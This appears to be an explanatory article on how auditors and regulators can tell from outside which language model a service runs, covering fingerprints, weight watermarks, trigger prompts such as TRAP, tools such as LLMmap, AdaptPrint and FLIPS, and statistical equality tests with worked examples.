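# Identifying a deployed AI model from its outputs: fingerprints, weight watermarks and their limits

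## What does it mean to identify a deployed AI model from outside?

Identifying a deployed AI model from its outputs means working out which model produces a service's answers by sending inputs and studying what comes back. The models here are large language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece. Most people who use one have no copy of it and send queries to an endpoint, the address of a service that returns the model's answers. The claimed model is the one the provider says is behind the endpoint, and users normally have only the provider's word that it is the one answering. Anything else that answers in its place, including an altered version of the claimed model, is a substitute.

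Suppose a safety institute has inspected a model and found it acceptable, and a company then opens a service that it says runs on that model. The institute can only send queries, as any customer can, and must try to determine whether the service runs the model it inspected. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count confidence on this point among the basic requirements of a secure evaluation. The two models can differ even when the company acts in good faith, since they note that developers often modify a model between the version that outside evaluators test and the version that customers get. Evaluators could repeat their tests through the public service and check that the model performs about as well as before, but they would still have to decide how large a difference to accept.

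Customers, model owners and regulators have the same problem. A customer who pays a reseller for a named model may get a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sells Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters but serves the 70-billion version, to save money or because the larger one is overloaded. Owners worry about copies of their models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how an internal model of the French company Mistral appeared on a public site in January 2024 after an employee of a business partner leaked it. An owner who suspects that a stranger's service runs on such a copy can usually only query the service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) wrote in *Model Equality Testing* that neither users nor regulators had a rigorous way to check for themselves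 what a service was running, and proposed a statistical test for doing so.

### How a model produces an answer

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions, learned in training. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (128,256 of them for Llama 3), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for each prompt a model defines a probability distribution over answers, and an auditor who sends the prompt sees one draw from it. Two different answers to the same prompt are therefore weak evidence that they came from different models.

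Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities without changing the weights. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2.

An auditor who doesn't know the temperature can easily mistake a change in temperature for a change of model. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far answers move when the temperature changes, using 41 checkpoints (saved versions of models' weights). Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved the answers further, on average, than swapping in another model of the same family (3.05 against 2.73 on one of its two distance measures). At 0.7 the shift was 3.72, close to the 4.00 that separated models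 of different families.

System prompts cause similar trouble. A system prompt is text placed ahead of the user's message, usually instructions about tone or conduct, and the user may never see it. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked models for the date through the reseller OpenRouter, which billed the question as 12 input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,247 for xAI's Grok 4.7. Parikh could not see the extra text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

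Three other operations change the model itself. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, which changes the weights. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model takes fewer resources to run but its probabilities change slightly. Distillation trains a different model on the first one's outputs, which passes on some of its behavior without copying its weights.

"The same model" can mean the same weights, or the same weights served in the same way. Outsiders always query a model together with its deployment configuration, which *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) calls a "model instance".

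### What the auditor can see

Some services return only text, while others also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. To estimate a token's probability from text alone, an auditor has to send the same prompt many times and count how often the token appears. If the true probability is 60%, a hundred replies give an estimate that is accurate only to within about ten percentage points either way. With log-probabilities, the auditor can get the probability from a single reply. Of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, seven returned some log-probabilities, ranging from a single token's to those of the top twenty, and four returned none.

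The third level is access to the weights, which an outsider could compare directly with a trusted file. In the literature, this is white-box access, and query access with no view of the weights, code or hardware is black-box access. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box level in between, where limited internal information is exposed. Log-probabilities are close to this level, but they count as part of query access because they arrive with the answer.

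Methods also differ in how much access they need to a reference copy, a trusted instance of the claimed model. Parikh's method needs only a record of the model's earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues need the source model's next-token scores to choose their questions. Some methods use the full weights to search for prompts with unusual effects. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model's owner prepares such prompts with full access and that a trusted third party stores them for later tests of the endpoint. An institute that had the weights during its inspection could, in principle, prepare and store such prompts before giving the weights back.

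### Identification, equality and provenance

Researchers who write about "which model is this?" are often answering different questions.

Identifying a deployed model from outside means determining which of a list of known models is answering. Parikh collected one-word replies to requests such as "Name a poet" from 94 models. Given forty new replies, the method picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for random guessing. It can only choose from the list, so if the model behind the endpoint isn't on it, the method still returns the nearest entry.

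An equality test checks whether the endpoint is exactly the claimed model. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same for the endpoint. Gao, Liang and Guestrin test the hypothesis that P and Q are equal on the prompts the auditor has chosen. The auditor rejects it if samples from the two differ by more than chance would explain. Because the test compares distributions of answers, it can be wrong about the weights in both directions. Different weights will pass if they behave alike on the chosen prompts, and the right weights may fail if they are behind a hidden system prompt. Parikh cites an experiment in which two equality tests wrongly rejected genuine models 67% and 53% of the time once someone had injected a prompt.

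Provenance testing checks whether a model was derived from a given one. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare a suspect model's outputs with those of its supposed parent to test whether the two agree more than unrelated models do. On two collections totaling over 600 models, 90 to 95% of the parent-child pairs they flagged were real, and they found 80 to 90% of all real pairs. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, which is small compared with most commercial models.

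An endpoint can pass a test of identification and still fail one of equality. When Parikh audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, 92 were identified as the model the provider claimed, but 18 of those 92 differed measurably from other providers' versions of the same model. Even a striking resemblance may not settle provenance. The company Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 and has not named a base model for it. In Parikh's data, its nearest neighbor was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and vice versa. Parikh concludes that the two answer alike but does not say that one derives from the other.

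The institute's question is closest to equality. Identification is too coarse, because a lightly fine-tuned version of the inspected model will probably still be identified as the original. A provenance test would also pass the fine-tuned version, and would be correct to, because that version descends from the inspected model.

### Fingerprints, weight watermarks and text watermarks

A fingerprint is an unintended pattern in a model's outputs that results from training. When prompted to name a smell, most models in Parikh's data answer "lavender", and a model that answers "petrichor" instead tends to repeat that answer. An outsider can record such patterns without the developer's help.

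A weight watermark is a mark deliberately trained or written into a model's weights. The most important kind under query access is the trigger mark, which makes the model give a secret response to a secret input. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a scheme that fine-tunes a model to give fixed replies to secret prompts. Adding such a mark requires control of the model beforehand, so this method can't identify a model that nobody marked.

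A text watermark is a statistical pattern added to generated text, typically by nudging the choice of tokens, to show later that a passage came from a certain service. It provides little evidence of which model wrote the passage because, as Cai and colleagues point out, one watermark may cover several models. Watermarking can also complicate an equality test, because it changes the outputs but need not change the weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat it as one of the distortions their test should detect.

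Authors use these terms inconsistently. Liu and colleagues found the same trigger technique labeled both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking", and Xu and colleagues classify weight watermarks as "invasive" fingerprinting. Checking whether anyone altered the model is safer than relying on the label.

### Surviving change and detecting change

An owner looking for stolen copies expects the thief to fine-tune or compress the model, so the owner needs a signal that survives those changes. But someone checking that a deployed model is still the one that was inspected needs a test that fails as soon as the weights change. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes verifying a model's lineage from detecting changes to one specific deployed model.

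A tool designed for a model's owner can mislead an inspector. For example, a provider might fine-tune a model that carries a robust trigger mark until the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. The mark would still work, so an inspector who checked only the mark would pass the model.

What counts as a defect in a fingerprint therefore depends on who is using it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) faults an earlier method, TRAP, because its specially optimized prompts miss fine-tuned and quantized derivatives of the model. That is a serious failing for an owner, but it is useful to an inspector who wants to detect any change to the weights, provided the prompts fail reliably after every such change.

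Researchers have deliberately built fragile tests. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) traces robust ownership marks to 2017 and fragile integrity checks to 2019, most of the early ones for image classifiers. Language models are harder to check because an unaltered model can give different answers to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues deal with this by searching for prompts where a small change in the weights is likely to change a particular token. For each prompt, they record the tokens the original model could plausibly produce at that point and flag the endpoint if any other token appears. With five such prompts, they detected at least 99.2% of altered models, including fine-tuned and compressed ones.

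A sensitive test will also flag a provider who has merely quantized the model. Whether that is an error depends partly on policy. Cai and colleagues warn that quantization and fine-tuning may have unintended effects on safety, which is a reason to flag them. The fragile-watermarking survey also covers "semi-fragile" designs, which are meant to tolerate pruning (the removal of some weights) but still react to a planted backdoor. It notes that tuning them to distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones is difficult. An auditor therefore has to decide which changes matter before choosing a test.

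### False alarms and missed substitutes

A test's false alarm rate is how often it flags an endpoint that does serve the claimed model, and its power is how often it detects a substitute. Gao, Liang and Guestrin set their false alarm rate at a conventional 5% and reached a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, with about ten samples per prompt. Collecting more samples can raise power without raising the false alarm rate.

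Neither a test's power nor its false alarm rate gives the probability that a flagged endpoint is really a substitute. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints are substituted, a test with 90% power and a 5% false alarm rate flags 45 of the substitutes and about 48 of the 950 genuine endpoints. Slightly more than half of the alarms are therefore false. With a 1% false alarm rate, there would be about 10 false alarms and 45 true ones.

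The same arithmetic applies when the institute checks one endpoint instead of a thousand. If it thought beforehand that the chance of a substitute was 5%, an alarm should raise that to about 49%, and a pass should lower it to about 0.6%. The second figure assumes that the provider has not arranged to pass the test. Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. Among the thousand endpoints, about 40 of the 50 substitutes would trigger two alarms in a row, compared with only 2 or 3 of the genuine endpoints. But a false alarm caused by a hidden system prompt will recur every time the auditor runs the test.

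Some tests also return no result. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, compared pairs of endpoints by the number of input tokens each reported for the same texts. Six of the 12 pairs held back for the final trial gave no valid comparison because of rate limits, account restrictions or missing counts. Chen recorded these as uninformative. Scoring them as mismatches would have marked two pairs of sibling models, one from Mistral and one from the GLM family, as unrelated.

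## How can a model be recognized from its text alone?

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, and some models answer correctly. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) reports correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. But Mistral's Mixtral answered that it was BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, and an open model called OpenChat 3.5 answered that it was GPT-4. This probably happens because developers fine-tune models on text generated by other models, including passages that state those models' names. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that named the wrong model or maker. Only one of the models tested gave its exact version. Others that answered correctly gave a family name such as "Llama", which doesn't help a customer who suspects that a reseller has swapped a large Llama for a small one.

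*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that name the wrong creator, claim another model's abilities, or point users to another model's documentation. When Zhang and colleagues used adversarial prompts, the models that named the wrong maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

An auditor should also distrust the model's answer because the provider writes the system prompt. Gubri and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo answered as Claude when the system prompt said it was Claude. A correct name is therefore little better evidence than the provider's own claim. Genuine models also give wrong names, so a wrong name is only weak evidence that the provider has substituted another model.

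In most methods of recognizing a model from its text, the auditor records how known models behave, then looks for the closest match. Even a wrong answer can help if the model gives it consistently. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini said it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly said it was Phi. An auditor who had recorded both answers beforehand could tell the two apart by asking the model what it was.

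### Classifiers trained on ordinary answers

A classifier can tell models apart even when no prompt asks which model is answering. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers to everyday prompts from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. Given a single new answer, it picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

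To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the answers and retrained it. Accuracy was still 88.9% after they shuffled the words in each answer, so word choice carries much of the signal regardless of order. GPT-4o favored "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". When filler replaced all the text and only the formatting remained, accuracy was 73.1%. After another model had paraphrased every answer, accuracy was still 91.4%, and with one-paragraph summaries it was 58.1%, so the models seem to differ in what they say as well as how they word it.

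Those five models each came from a different company. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions alone, it was 63.1%, against 50% for guessing. This result is more relevant to someone worried that a model has been swapped for a cheaper one from the same family. All these figures are for single answers, and combining the predictions for many answers should raise them.

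The classifier was also poor at recognizing settings. It picked the right temperature out of five only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is probably because temperature mostly affects how often a model gives each answer, which an auditor can see only by comparing many answers.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, applied the same idea to conversations to help investigators identify the model behind a scam chatbot without alerting its operator. They had a "detective" model hold ordinary conversations with chatbots they had built from six base models and 40 system prompts. A simple classifier using word counts, character sequences and punctuation identified the base model 98% of the time from a few turns. It separated OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from the larger gpt-oss-120b with 95% accuracy.

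That 98% comes entirely from laboratory conversations. Real scammers don't disclose their base models, so White and colleagues could not check whether the method attributed real scam conversations to the right model. On real scam conversations from Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, they tested only whether two conversations came from the same account. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair (0.5 is chance). Scammers often repeat scripted messages, and the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.81 once the researchers removed the repeats. The method can therefore help link scam accounts, but its accuracy at identifying the models behind them is unknown.

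### Choosing the questions

An auditor who chooses the questions well needs far fewer answers. LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini and colleagues built in 2024, sends only eight queries. They looked for questions whose answers differ between models but stay much the same for any one model, whatever its system prompt or temperature. Their pool of about 50 included harmful requests (which models refuse in characteristic wording), garbled inputs that mixed languages, ethical questions and questions about the model's own training. A search then picked eight that worked well together, including some that were weak on their own but separated models that the others did not.

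To compare the answers, LLMmap uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small neural network takes the lists for the eight questions and answers and outputs the name of a model. Pasquini and colleagues trained this network on 42 model versions, each running under 75 different configurations, and tested it with system prompts and settings that were not used in training. The network was right 95.3% of the time, and about 90% with only the first three questions. Its worst result, about 85%, was for Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with a fine-tuned version of that model.

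LLMmap has done much worse in later tests. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested it on 12 models, each under 18 system prompts, many of them long instructions like those in real applications. LLMmap had to choose among 27 candidates, including recent models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4. It named the right one in 36.6% of cases when its reference answers came from a single general-purpose system prompt. It reached 57.4% when the references came from many system prompts and the only candidates were the 12 target models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace 22 modified models to their parents, and LLMmap's first choice was right for five.

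Researchers presenting rival methods ran all these tests, and they changed the task or the system prompts as well as the models. The tests therefore don't show how much of the drop is due to newer models, but an auditor today shouldn't expect anything close to 95%. LLMmap's questions are also conspicuous. Li and colleagues found that a standard safety filter flagged four of the eight as attempted jailbreaks.

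Their own method, AdaptPrint, starts from the idea that a long system prompt can influence an answer more than a short question does. It therefore uses the endpoint's own answers as material for further questions. An auxiliary model first writes a question on the service's subject, such as shopping or databases, and the endpoint answers it. AdaptPrint then makes three comparisons:

- It puts the same question to every candidate model and compares the answers.
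- It gives each candidate the first part of the endpoint's answer, asks it to continue, and compares the result with what the endpoint actually wrote next.
- It asks the endpoint and the candidates a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange as context, and compares those answers too.

The second comparison relies on a model being more likely than other models to continue its own text as it did originally. The similarity measure combines how close two answers are in meaning, measured with embeddings, and the share of short word sequences they have in common.

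With three starting questions, AdaptPrint picked the right model out of 27 in 80.6% of cases and ranked it in the top five in 92.1%. With one starting question, it was right only 56% to 66% of the time. A full test cost about four cents per endpoint. AdaptPrint often missed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, because that model's long answers shared too small a proportion of their wording with the reference answers. Most of the candidates were small or inexpensive models, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on the most capable ones.

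### A prompt made for one model

Gubri and colleagues built TRAP for the narrower question of whether an endpoint is running one particular model. The auditor first uses that model's weights to optimize a suffix, a string of apparently meaningless tokens, until the model answers a request for a random number with one the auditor chose in advance, such as 314. The auditor then sends the same request and suffix to the endpoint. Other models should return an arbitrary number. If the target has four digits, an unrelated model that chose evenly would return it about once in 10,000 tries.

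The suffix must not reveal the target. When Gubri and colleagues put no restrictions on the suffix, other models returned the target meant for Llama 2 7B in 3.82% of tries. After they banned digits, number words and related terms, the rate fell to 0.13%. In their main test, which used four-digit targets, Llama 2 7B returned the target 95.2% of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Llama 2 13B never returned the target when the suffix had worked on Llama 2 7B. Longer targets reduce accidental matches but are harder to produce. With five digits, the success rate for Llama 2 7B was only 76.8%.

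If the model returns the planned number, the auditor has strong evidence that it is the expected model. A different number is harder to interpret, because the genuine model fails to return the planned one about one time in twenty. An auditor could therefore prepare ten suffixes. At these rates, the genuine model should give nine or ten of the planned answers, and an unrelated model will usually give none. But Gubri and colleagues found that some system prompts made the method unreliable, and a hidden system prompt could make all ten suffixes fail.

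TRAP also needs the weights of the model it is looking for, so *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) calls such methods "semi-black-box". A customer of a closed model therefore can't use TRAP, but an institute that had the weights during its inspection could. Gubri and colleagues optimized suffixes only for models of 7 billion parameters, all from 2023, so their results are weak evidence of how well TRAP would work on the much larger models of 2026.

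### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models asked for a random number return some numbers much more often than others. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked several models for a number between 1 and 100, thirty times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. These preferences are stable enough to serve as a fingerprint, and each reply costs almost nothing.

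Bruckner used ten requests, including ones for a random letter, a favorite color, an animal, a city and a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner sent each of the 40 combinations of request and language to 165 models through OpenRouter, usually 30 times at temperature 1. The system prompt required a one-word answer, and any optional reasoning was turned off. Collecting about 326,000 replies cost $34.44.

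A model's fingerprint is its set of 40 answer distributions. To compare two models on one request, let P be the first model's distribution and Q the second's, and let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a distribution is: H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

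Suppose model A answers 42 in 90% of replies and 37 in the other 10%, while model B gives each number half the time. Averaging the two distributions gives 70% for 42 and 30% for 37. The entropies are about 0.469 for A, 1 for B and 0.881 for the average. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus half of each model's entropy, which is 0.881 − 0.235 − 0.5, or about 0.147. If A always answered 42 and B always answered 47, the divergence would be 1. The distance between two models is their average divergence over the requests for which both gave at least ten valid replies.

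A single model's replies vary from sample to sample, so Bruckner split each model's replies into two halves and measured the distances between halves. The median distance was 0.140 for halves from the same model and 0.463 for halves from different models.

Bruckner first tested whether a fingerprint reveals a model's family by removing each model in turn and assigning it to the family of its nearest neighbor among the rest. This was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for chance. The method correctly placed 90% of the GPT models but only 58% of the Llama models. It missed Nemotron Super, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3, because the model's fingerprint was closer to Qwen's, probably as a result of heavy further training. Parikh reached 92.5% with a similar set of one-word questions, but the results are not directly comparable because the right model was always in Parikh's catalog.

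The second test was verification: does this endpoint serve the model that the provider claims? The auditor accepts the claim if the distance from a stored fingerprint is below some threshold. A strict threshold rejects more genuine models, and a loose one accepts more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common. With all 40 combinations it was 7.3%. Fewer questions gave a cheaper but less reliable test:

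| Combinations used | Queries, at 15 each | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

A 7.3% error rate is good for the price but too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served a substitute model, the test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 of the 950 genuine ones.

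The conditions were also fairly easy. Each genuine trial compared two halves of data collected in the same run. When Bruckner compared the same model across different providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The impostors were the other models in the collection, mostly from other families, so the error rate would probably be higher for a quantized or lightly fine-tuned copy of the claimed model. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before they answer, including some important current ones, because the method depends on the model's immediate reply. Fingerprints go out of date whenever a developer updates a model, so the auditor has to keep collecting new ones.

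### Telling configurations apart

The methods above mostly try to recognize a model whatever its settings. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLIPS* that a regulator instead needs to detect changes, because a new system prompt or a small change to the weights can make a safe model unsafe. They gave LLMmap several models whose weights had been edited to stop them from refusing requests. LLMmap generally identified these as the originals, so a regulator relying on it would usually have missed the change.

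The FLIPS method prompts a model to write a random sequence using two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the result to zeros and ones. It then computes 57 statistics for each sequence. More than half come from a set of tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for checking random number generators. From these statistics, a classifier first identifies the model that wrote the sequence and then that model's configuration.

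This works because models are bad at choosing at random. Richardeau and colleagues found that the two words usually had nearly equal probabilities at fewer than a quarter of the steps in a sequence. At the other steps, one word was clearly more likely. These probabilities depend on the weights, the system prompt and the temperature, so a change to any of them can show up in the sequence.

The benchmark had 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models, with different temperatures, system prompts and levels of quantization. FLIPS identified the exact configuration 60% of the time with 8 queries, 77% with 32 and 83% with 64. LLMmap, retrained on the same configurations, never did better than 33%. FLIPS almost always got the underlying model right, and its mistakes mainly involved the system prompt or the quantization. At temperature 1 with no system prompt, it recognized models quantized to 4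 bits 87% of the time, but those quantized to 8 bits, a milder change, only 61% of the time. It recognized models edited to stop refusing 75% of the time.

Of the text-only methods here, FLIPS comes closest to letting the inspecting institute check whether the model it approved is running in its approved form. But Richardeau and colleagues assume an honest provider that doesn't try to detect or manipulate the test. They compare the fingerprint to a license plate, which is useful even though people can forge it.

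### When the substitute is not in the catalog

Most of the accuracies so far come from closed-set recognition, where the model is always in the auditor's catalog and the method only has to pick it out. In open-set recognition, the model may be missing from the catalog, so the method must also be able to return "none of these".

A closed-set classifier assigns every text to one of the models it was trained on, even if the text came from a different model. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier without Grok and then gave it Grok's answers, and it labeled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT. If a service claimed to run ChatGPT but actually ran Grok, an auditor could easily take such a result as confirmation of the claim.

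Pasquini and colleagues also built an open-set version of LLMmap. It turns a model's eight answers into a signature, a list of 384 numbers, and finds the nearest signature in a database. The auditor can add a new model by storing its signature, without retraining anything. Accuracy was 91% for models used in training and 81% for models added afterwards. They trained a second classifier to decide whether a model was missing from the database, and it was right about 82% of the time.

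Other methods reject a match that isn't convincing enough. AdaptPrint, for example, accepts its best candidate only if it beats the second-best by some margin. In every case the auditor has to choose how strict to be. *CAPTA* (2026), which identifies the models behind AI agents, shows the trade-off between catching unknown models and identifying known ones. With 20 known and 5 unknown models, a strict setting caught 94.5% of the unknown models but correctly identified only 89.8% of the known ones. A lenient setting identified 98.6% of the known models but caught only 79.7% of the unknown ones. A setting in between identified 94.7% of the known models and caught 89.9% of the unknown ones. In Hu and colleagues' tests with 24 known and 6 unknown models, their method accepted more than twice as many correct matches as LLMmap.

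*CAPTA*'s results look good enough to be useful, but its unknowns were entire models chosen at random from a varied group. FLIPS had a harder problem, because its unknowns were configurations and most closely resembled others in the catalog. With about 10% of the configurations left out of the catalog, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from the missing ones as unknown, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In 91% of cases, the catalog entry it chose for a missing configuration differed from the true one in a single respect, such as the system prompt. When every missing configuration differed from everything in the catalog in at least two respects, the AUC for detection rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

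This is a problem for the institute because the substitute it has most reason to worry about is a slightly altered version of the model it inspected. That version would be very close to a catalog entry but almost certainly not in the catalog. While it has the weights, the institute could fine-tune and quantize the model in various ways and record the fingerprints of the resulting versions too, but it would still have to guess which alterations the provider might make.

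## How does an auditor test whether an endpoint serves the claimed model?

An auditor who has a reference copy of the claimed model can run an equality test, which compares the endpoint's answers with the copy's answers to the same prompts. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It doesn't require a catalog of other models, so it can detect an altered version that nobody has recorded before.

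With P for the reference copy and Q for the endpoint, as before, the null hypothesis is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every answer y and every prompt x in the auditor's set.

The auditor needs a test that measures partial similarity between answers. Counting how often each answer appears doesn't work, because long answers almost never repeat. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10^255 possible answers of 50 tokens.

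### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues use a measure of distance between distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Their preferred choice, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. "On the mat" and "on the rug" match in two positions out of three. The squared discrepancy is

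MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where k is the kernel, E means the average, y and y′ are two answers from the reference copy, and z and z′ are two answers from the endpoint, all to the same prompt. If the two models are the same, answers from opposite sides should match as often as answers from the same side, and the result should be close to zero.

Suppose the reference copy and the endpoint each answer the same prompt four times. The reference copy answers "on the mat" three times and "on the rug" once. The endpoint answers "on a mat" three times and "on a rug" once. The four answers from each side form six pairs, of which three match in all three word positions and three match in two, so the average is 2.5 matches per pair. Pairing each reference answer with each endpoint answer gives 16 pairs. The first word always matches, the second never does, and the third matches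 in 10 pairs, so the average is 1.625. The estimate of MMD² is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1.625 = 1.75.

The auditor can run a permutation test to decide whether 1.75 is more than chance would produce. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which answers carry the label "endpoint". So the auditor pools the eight answers, splits them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recalculates the discrepancy each time. Only two of the 70 splits give 1.75 or more, and these are the original split and the same split with the labels swapped. The next highest value is 0.58. The p-value is the share of splits at least as extreme as the real one, which here is 2/70 or 2.9%, so an auditor who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would reject the null hypothesis.

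With three answers on each side, there would be only 20 splits, and the p-value could not fall below 10% however different the models were. With hundreds of answers there are too many splits to list, so auditors try perhaps a thousand at random. An auditor with plenty of reference answers can instead repeatedly draw pairs of samples from the reference copy and measure how large the discrepancy gets when both samples come from the same model. Gao and colleagues did this in their main tests and note that the permutation test may have less power.

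The Hamming kernel can miss differences between models because it effectively compares only how often each token appears at each position. For example, one model might answer "heads tails" or "tails heads" with equal probability, and another "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability. Both words are equally common at both positions in both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Other kernels can in principle detect any difference, but they need more data. One of them counts only identical answers as similar, and a small sample of long answers may not contain any matches.

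### What the test detects

Gao and colleagues tested the method with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, with up to 50 tokens each. Power against quantization varied enormously between models:

| Reference model | Power against 4-bit version | Power against 8-bit version |
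|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The false alarm rate in these tests was 4% to 6%, so the test was useless against the 8-bit version of Gemma 2 9B. A test that worked on one model may not work on another, so an auditor should first measure its power on the claimed model.

Many services return text without showing how it divides into tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which weakens the test. Power against the 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B fell from 79% to 30%, although collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised it to 96%. Power was still 100% when a model from another family replaced the claimed one. For replacements within the Llama family, it was mostly between 75% and 100%, with one pair at 53%.

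The fine-tuning results matter most to the institute. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate, and the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data. It did so even when the training data was code and the test prompts were Wikipedia fragments. Fine-tuning on one subject apparently changes a model's answers on others, so an auditor may not need to guess what the provider trained the model on.

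The test also raised an alarm 97% to 100% of the time when the endpoint ran the right model at temperature 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

### Why honest endpoints differ

In principle, an auditor could run a simpler test by turning off the randomness. With greedy decoding, a model always picks its most probable token, so two copies of the same model should give identical answers. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They sent 100 prompts to several services and compared the answers with those from their own copies, but the outputs never matched exactly.

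They attribute this to differences between providers' software and to small variations in how graphics chips calculate. A chip rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and the batch, which is the group of users' requests that the provider processes together. The difference usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token.

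The reference copy must also receive the same input as the endpoint. This includes the template, which places markers and standard text around the user's message. Gao and colleagues found that the default Llama 3.1 template in a popular software library inserted the current date. The input token counts reported by the services matched the older Llama 3 template, which has no date, so the researchers used that one. With the default template, they would have been comparing answers to different prompts.

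An auditor may choose to accept some differences. When testing commercial services, Gao and colleagues treated both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version as legitimate. They ran the test against each and raised an alarm only if the endpoint failed both tests. Their null hypothesis was composite, meaning that it allowed more than one legitimate distribution of outputs. Accepting more versions makes false accusations rarer but also makes it easier for a substitute to pass.

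Other text-based checks are worse at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A single answer seems to contain almost no trace of quantization. An equality test can still detect quantization in some models because the test adds up very small differences over many answers to the same prompts.

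Benchmark scores were not much better at detecting a substituted model. Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%. A provider that doesn't disclose the temperature can also blame a slightly low score on a high temperature.

### When only some answers come from the substitute

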